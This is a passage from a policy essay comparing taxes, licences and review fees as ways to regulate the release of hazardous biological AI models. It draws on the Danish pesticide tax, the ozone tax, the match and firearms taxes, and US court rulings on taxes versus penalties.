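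The new tax gives each product a "load" score that combines toxicity to people, how the substance behaves in the environment, and harm to other species such as birds, fish and earthworms, according to Umweltbundesamt's *New pesticide tax and indicator in Denmark*. Nielsen's *The Danish pesticide tax* gives a basic rate of 50 kroner per kilogram of active substance, plus 107 kroner for each unit of health or environmental load. In a simplified example, a product with one kilogram of active substance and one unit of load is taxed at 157 kroner, while one with the same amount of active substance and six units is taxed at 692 kroner. A farmer who can control the same weeds with the milder product saves 535 kroner in tax by switching. The government returns the revenue to farmers by cutting taxes on land.

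Danish farmers bought 29% less pesticide in 2013 than in 2012, according to AgroPages' *Danish farmers using less pesticide in 2013*. This drop overstates the tax's effect, because many farmers had stocked up before the tax rose. The environment minister, Kirsten Brosbøl, said the full effect would not be visible until 2015 because of this hoarding, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Farmers using less pesticide* (2014). Farmers in France, Norway and Sweden also stocked up before pesticide taxes rose.

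The official evaluation, *Evaluering af den omlagte pesticidafgift* by Nielsen, Pedersen and colleagues (2020), provides a better measure. It found that the average load per hectare fell by 16% between 2012 and 2017 as farmers switched to less harmful products, according to a summary by Chemycal, a news service on chemical regulation. Arable and pig farms cut their load more than cattle farms, partly because they had relied more on the products whose tax rose most. The government had aimed for a 40% cut from 2011 levels by 2015, but the different baselines make the two figures hard to compare. The 16% is a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes in farming may explain some of the fall.

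A 16% fall in load is useful when each unit does about the same damage to streams and wildlife, because damage then falls by roughly 16% too. A 16% fall in the number of groups releasing dangerous virology models would be much less useful, because an attacker could use a model from any of the remaining groups.

### What made these hazards possible to grade

The ozone tax measured different chemicals on a single scale of ozone damage, so officials could add them together. One pound of Halon-1301 does about as much damage as ten pounds of CFC-11, so its tax per pound should be ten times as high. Chemists could estimate each chemical's damage factor from its properties, and the countries in the Montreal Protocol agreed on a common list of factors. The tax office only had to look up the factor and multiply it by the base tax rate.

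The Danish tax depends on an earlier licensing decision. The Danish EPA's *Load tax related to plant protection products* explains that the tax applies to authorised products. A manufacturer must therefore get permission to sell a pesticide before any farmer pays the tax on it. Denmark bans the products it has not authorised and taxes the others at different rates. The toxicity tests that support the approval also supply much of the data for the load score.

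No comparable scale exists for dangerous biological models. The Global Risk Index sorts tools into colours and the Biosecurity Data Levels run from 0 to 4, but both are only rankings. A tax rate would have to reflect whether a Red tool is twice or 1,000 times as dangerous as an Amber one, which a ranking doesn't show. The danger from several models also doesn't add up as the damage from chemicals does. And a user can fine-tune a model into a more dangerous class after its developer has paid the tax, whereas a pound of CFC-11 keeps the same ozone-depletion factor.

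The closest thing to a depletion factor is the method described earlier for converting capability test results into expected deaths a year, but its estimates are very uncertain. Toxicologists know the lethal doses of many substances, which seems to make chemistry more promising, but a tax on a model would have to cover molecules that nobody has made yet.

Other effects of AI are easier to tax in proportion to their harm. A government could tax a data centre's metered electricity, weighting each kilowatt-hour by the carbon its power station emits. It could tax self-driving cars by their crashes per million miles. These taxes could work much like the one on ozone-depleting chemicals because the harms are frequent and roughly additive, unlike a pandemic.

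### The match tax

Congress has also used taxes as bans. In the early 1900s, workers who made matches with white phosphorus could develop "phossy jaw", a disease that destroyed the jawbone. Several European countries agreed in 1906 to ban these matches. Many American lawyers doubted that Congress could ban manufacturing within a state, so in 1912 Congress taxed the matches at two cents per hundred, more than they usually sold for. It also required manufacturers to register and put stamps on their packages, and it banned imports and exports.

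Production of the matches soon ended, and the tax raised almost nothing. By the three questions, this was regulation by category, because hardly anyone chose to pay the tax and a factory that installed better ventilation owed the same two cents as one that did not. Congress kept the tax until 1976, decades after production had ended.

The match tax removed a hazard quickly and with little administration, but it had two advantages that a tax on virology models would lack. A simple chemical test could show whether a match contained white phosphorus, and factories had a cheap substitute. The Diamond Match Company had given up its American patent on a safer compound in 1911 so that its competitors could use it. A version trained without dangerous viral data might be a comparable substitute for some biological models, but there may be no substitute for a model whose purpose is to predict how a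 human virus will evolve.

### The firearms tax

The National Firearms Act of 1934 was close to a ban at first but became a registration system. It placed a $200 tax (nearly $5,000 in today's money) on making or transferring machine guns, silencers, and short-barreled rifles and shotguns. The tax roughly doubled the price of a new Thompson submachine gun. Buyers also had to register, and they now submit fingerprints and photographs and wait for federal approval before they can take the weapon home.

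Congress never adjusted the $200 tax for inflation, so over 90 years it went from a severe deterrent to a modest fee, and Americans have registered millions of silencers. In 1986 Congress stopped relying on the tax for machine guns and barred civilians from acquiring newly made ones. A fixed tax on AI releases could lose its force much faster. A charge of $100 million would stop most university groups but might not deter a leading AI company.

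In July 2025 Congress cut the tax to zero for silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and a few other weapons, starting in January 2026, but left it at $200 for machine guns and explosive devices such as grenades. Registration remained compulsory for both groups. Applications surged when the zero rate began, which suggests that the $200 tax had still led some buyers to wait.

Gun owners, dealers and advocacy groups then challenged the registration rules in several federal courts, in cases including *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF* and *Brown v. ATF*. They argue that Congress could require registration only to collect a tax, and that a tax of zero leaves nothing to collect. The government replies that manufacturers and dealers still pay yearly taxes under the Act, and that Congress can in any case require registration under its power to regulate interstate commerce.

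A similar question arose recently over health insurance. Congress cut the payment owed by people without insurance to zero starting in 2019, and a federal appeals court ruled that a payment of zero could no longer count as a tax. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2021 because the challengers could not show that an unenforceable rule had harmed them. Someone who must give the government fingerprints to buy a silencer can show harm more easily, so courts may have to answer the question in the firearms cases.

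A government could similarly use a tax to build a register of biological models. A $200 tax on each of the 1,131 tools in the Global Risk Index would raise only about $226,000, but officials would learn who was developing each tool. That information might be more useful than any deterrent effect. If Congress wanted the register to last, basing it on the power to regulate commerce from the start would be safer than relying on a tax that a later Congress could cut.

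### How American courts separate a tax from a penalty

Whether a charge is a tax or a penalty matters because the Constitution gives Congress a separate power to tax. A real tax can rest on that power alone, even if it discourages something Congress could not forbid directly, while a penalty needs support from some other power.

In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), the Supreme Court struck down a federal tax on factories and mines that employed children. The tax was 10% of a company's profits for the year, and officials had charged the furniture company more than $6,000 for employing one boy under 14. The Court treated the tax as a penalty because it was heavy and was the same whether a company employed one child for a day or hundreds all year. The Court also pointed out that the tax applied only to employers who knew a child's age, which is typical of punishment, and that Labor Department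 inspectors helped enforce it.

The Court was more lenient in *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), when a dealer challenged a separate $200 yearly tax under the National Firearms Act. The justices declined to examine Congress's motives and noted that every tax discourages the taxed activity to some extent. They upheld this one because it raised some revenue, although only 27 dealers paid it in 1934 and 22 in 1935.

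In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court upheld the payment that most people without health insurance owed under the Affordable Care Act. The payment could not exceed the cost of insurance, it did not depend on whether anyone had knowingly broken a rule, and the IRS collected it by its normal methods. The government expected about four million people a year to pay. The Court also stressed that people who paid had done nothing unlawful.

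By these standards, the $1 million tax in the sample schedule seems likely to survive a court challenge, but the $100 million tax is less certain. In its favor, it would apply whether or not a developer knew its model was dangerous, developers who paid could lawfully release their models, and it might raise some money. But it would be many times what most developers in the class could pay, it would not vary with their precautions, and biosecurity officials would have to help assess it. Setting the tax according to each model's risk would therefore make it easier to defend in court, as well as a better price for that risk.

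Congress probably doesn't need the taxing power to regulate AI models, because courts have read its power over interstate commerce broadly since the late 1930s. A tax also would not avoid the free-speech objection to licensing the publication of models. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, because it singled out the press. A university could make a similar argument against a special tax on publishing virology models.

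### How far the two instruments can converge

In *Instrument Choice is Instrument Design*, Weisbach argues that within a single country the choice between a tax and a quantity limit matters less than how well the government designs either one. Both can vary with quantity and change as officials learn more. Kaplow makes the related point that, in climate policy, a permit scheme can produce the same price as a tax that rises with emissions if the government adjusts the number of permits in the right way.

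The same reasoning applies to model releases. A tax that depends on the result of a safety test can work much like a licence, and a licence that any developer can get by paying $1 million has the same effect as a $1 million tax. So a government can build a licensing system out of tax rates, but a tax isn't a licensing system just because its rates differ by field.

A laboratory worth $20 million cannot pay $100 million, so the top rate in the sample schedule is a ban for that laboratory. It can pay the $1 million rate for animal viruses, and will if release is worth more than that, so that rate is still a price. The laboratory may instead decide that a model isn't worth the money, or train one on safer data and pay $10,000.

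The ban works only if the government collects the tax before release. Afterwards, officials could recover at most $20 million, the same limit that weakens liability. A researcher determined to publish might accept that loss or release the model through a company with no assets. Congress would therefore have to make it a crime to release a model without paying, and the law would then forbid release except by developers with $100 million to spend.

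This laboratory can afford a corrective tax only if its model adds less than the earlier threshold of a 1 in 500,000 probability of catastrophe. The tax therefore leaves small developers a choice only over models that add little risk, while only rich developers can choose to pay it for more dangerous ones. So the objection that the tax turns into regulation holds for the most dangerous models but not for the less dangerous ones.

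Weisbach finds that taxes and limits differ more when used across countries than within one. Governments have to coordinate their systems, which makes design less flexible, and the temptation to cheat and the effects of cheating differ between the two instruments. He favours taxes for controlling greenhouse gases worldwide, but that preference probably does not extend to dangerous models. A country that under-taxes its factories adds a little to the world's emissions, while a country that allows the release of a single dangerous model makes it available to every other country.

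### Why the fiscal form might still matter

Two instruments with the same economic effect can differ in how easily a government can adopt and run them. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax laws through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 votes. Several AI safety bills are waiting in Congress, so an easier route would be valuable.

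The firearms tax shows the limits of that route. In 2025 some members of Congress wanted to use reconciliation to remove silencers and short-barrelled guns from the National Firearms Act. The Senate's parliamentarian advised that this broke the rule against provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so Congress cut the tax to zero and left registration in place. The same rule could block parts of an AI release tax. The rates might qualify, but adding testing requirements and a ban on release without approval might not. A tax so high that nobody would pay it could also fail, because it would raise no revenue.

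Faivre and Cen also argue that tax offices already know how to assess, collect and audit, and that small firms find a new tax easier to handle than a new system of regulation. This is a good argument for taxes on electricity or sales, but a much weaker one for a tax that depends on what a virus model can do, because a tax auditor has no way to judge that. Another advantage, according to Faivre and Cen, is that a tax can be based on measurable quantities without settling disputed definitions of AI. A tax that differs by domain loses most of this advantage because its rate depends on a definition.

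A tax could also pay for oversight. Faivre and Cen report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, could receive up to $10 million in 2026. In the example with 50 groups, the $1 million tax would raise twice that. But Congress would have to reserve the money for oversight. Revenue from the ozone tax went into the general budget, as Boroshok notes, while taxes on oil and other chemicals paid to clean up spills and toxic waste. An agency that depended on release taxes would also lose income whenever it persuaded a developer not to release a model.

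Despite these advantages, Faivre and Cen warn that firms may treat a tax as permission to carry on. An experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini supports this concern. They studied ten day-care centres in Israel, some of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled at those centres and stayed high after they dropped the fine, apparently because parents came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

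The day-care fines were tiny, and a large tax could deter people even if it weakened their sense of obligation. But much of the caution in biological AI is voluntary, including the filtering of viral data for ESM3 and Evo 2. If other developers felt that paying a modest tax fulfilled their obligation, they could be less careful than they would have been with no tax. A licence is less likely to have this effect, because its conditions tell developers what they must do.

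### Licence fees

A government can raise money from developers without letting them buy permission. A licence fee pays for reviewing an application, which the agency can still refuse. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review most new drugs. Faivre and Cen cite the agency's fees on tobacco companies as a precedent for making an industry pay for its own oversight.

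Setting a fee requires much less knowledge than setting a corrective tax, because the agency needs to know only what a review costs and doesn't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. If the agency charged developers the earlier figure of $200,000 for each of the 13 tools in the Global Risk Index's top class, it might drive away useful academic work. Spreading the same total across all 1,131 tools would lower the fee to about $2,300 per tool, but the developers of many harmless tools would then pay for the review of a few dangerous ones.

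Fees can still reflect hazard. EPA describes a scheme in the San Francisco Bay Area that weighted each facility's emissions of 81 substances by toxicity and adjusted the rate each year to cover the programme's cost. In 1992 about 1,200 facilities paid a total of $1.16 million, an average of just under $1,000 each. Most of the hospitals and metal-plating firms with especially toxic emissions installed the best available controls soon afterwards. Local officials thought the fees had helped, but other rules took effect in the same period, so EPA could not separate the effect of the fees from that of the rules.

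An agency for biological models could charge in a similar way, with higher fees for models that need closer testing and discounts for developers who keep the weights on a secure server. Developers would then have some financial reason to be careful, even though the fee would be far below the expected harm. The agency should collect the fee when a developer applies, not when it grants a licence, so that it doesn't lose revenue by refusing a dangerous model.
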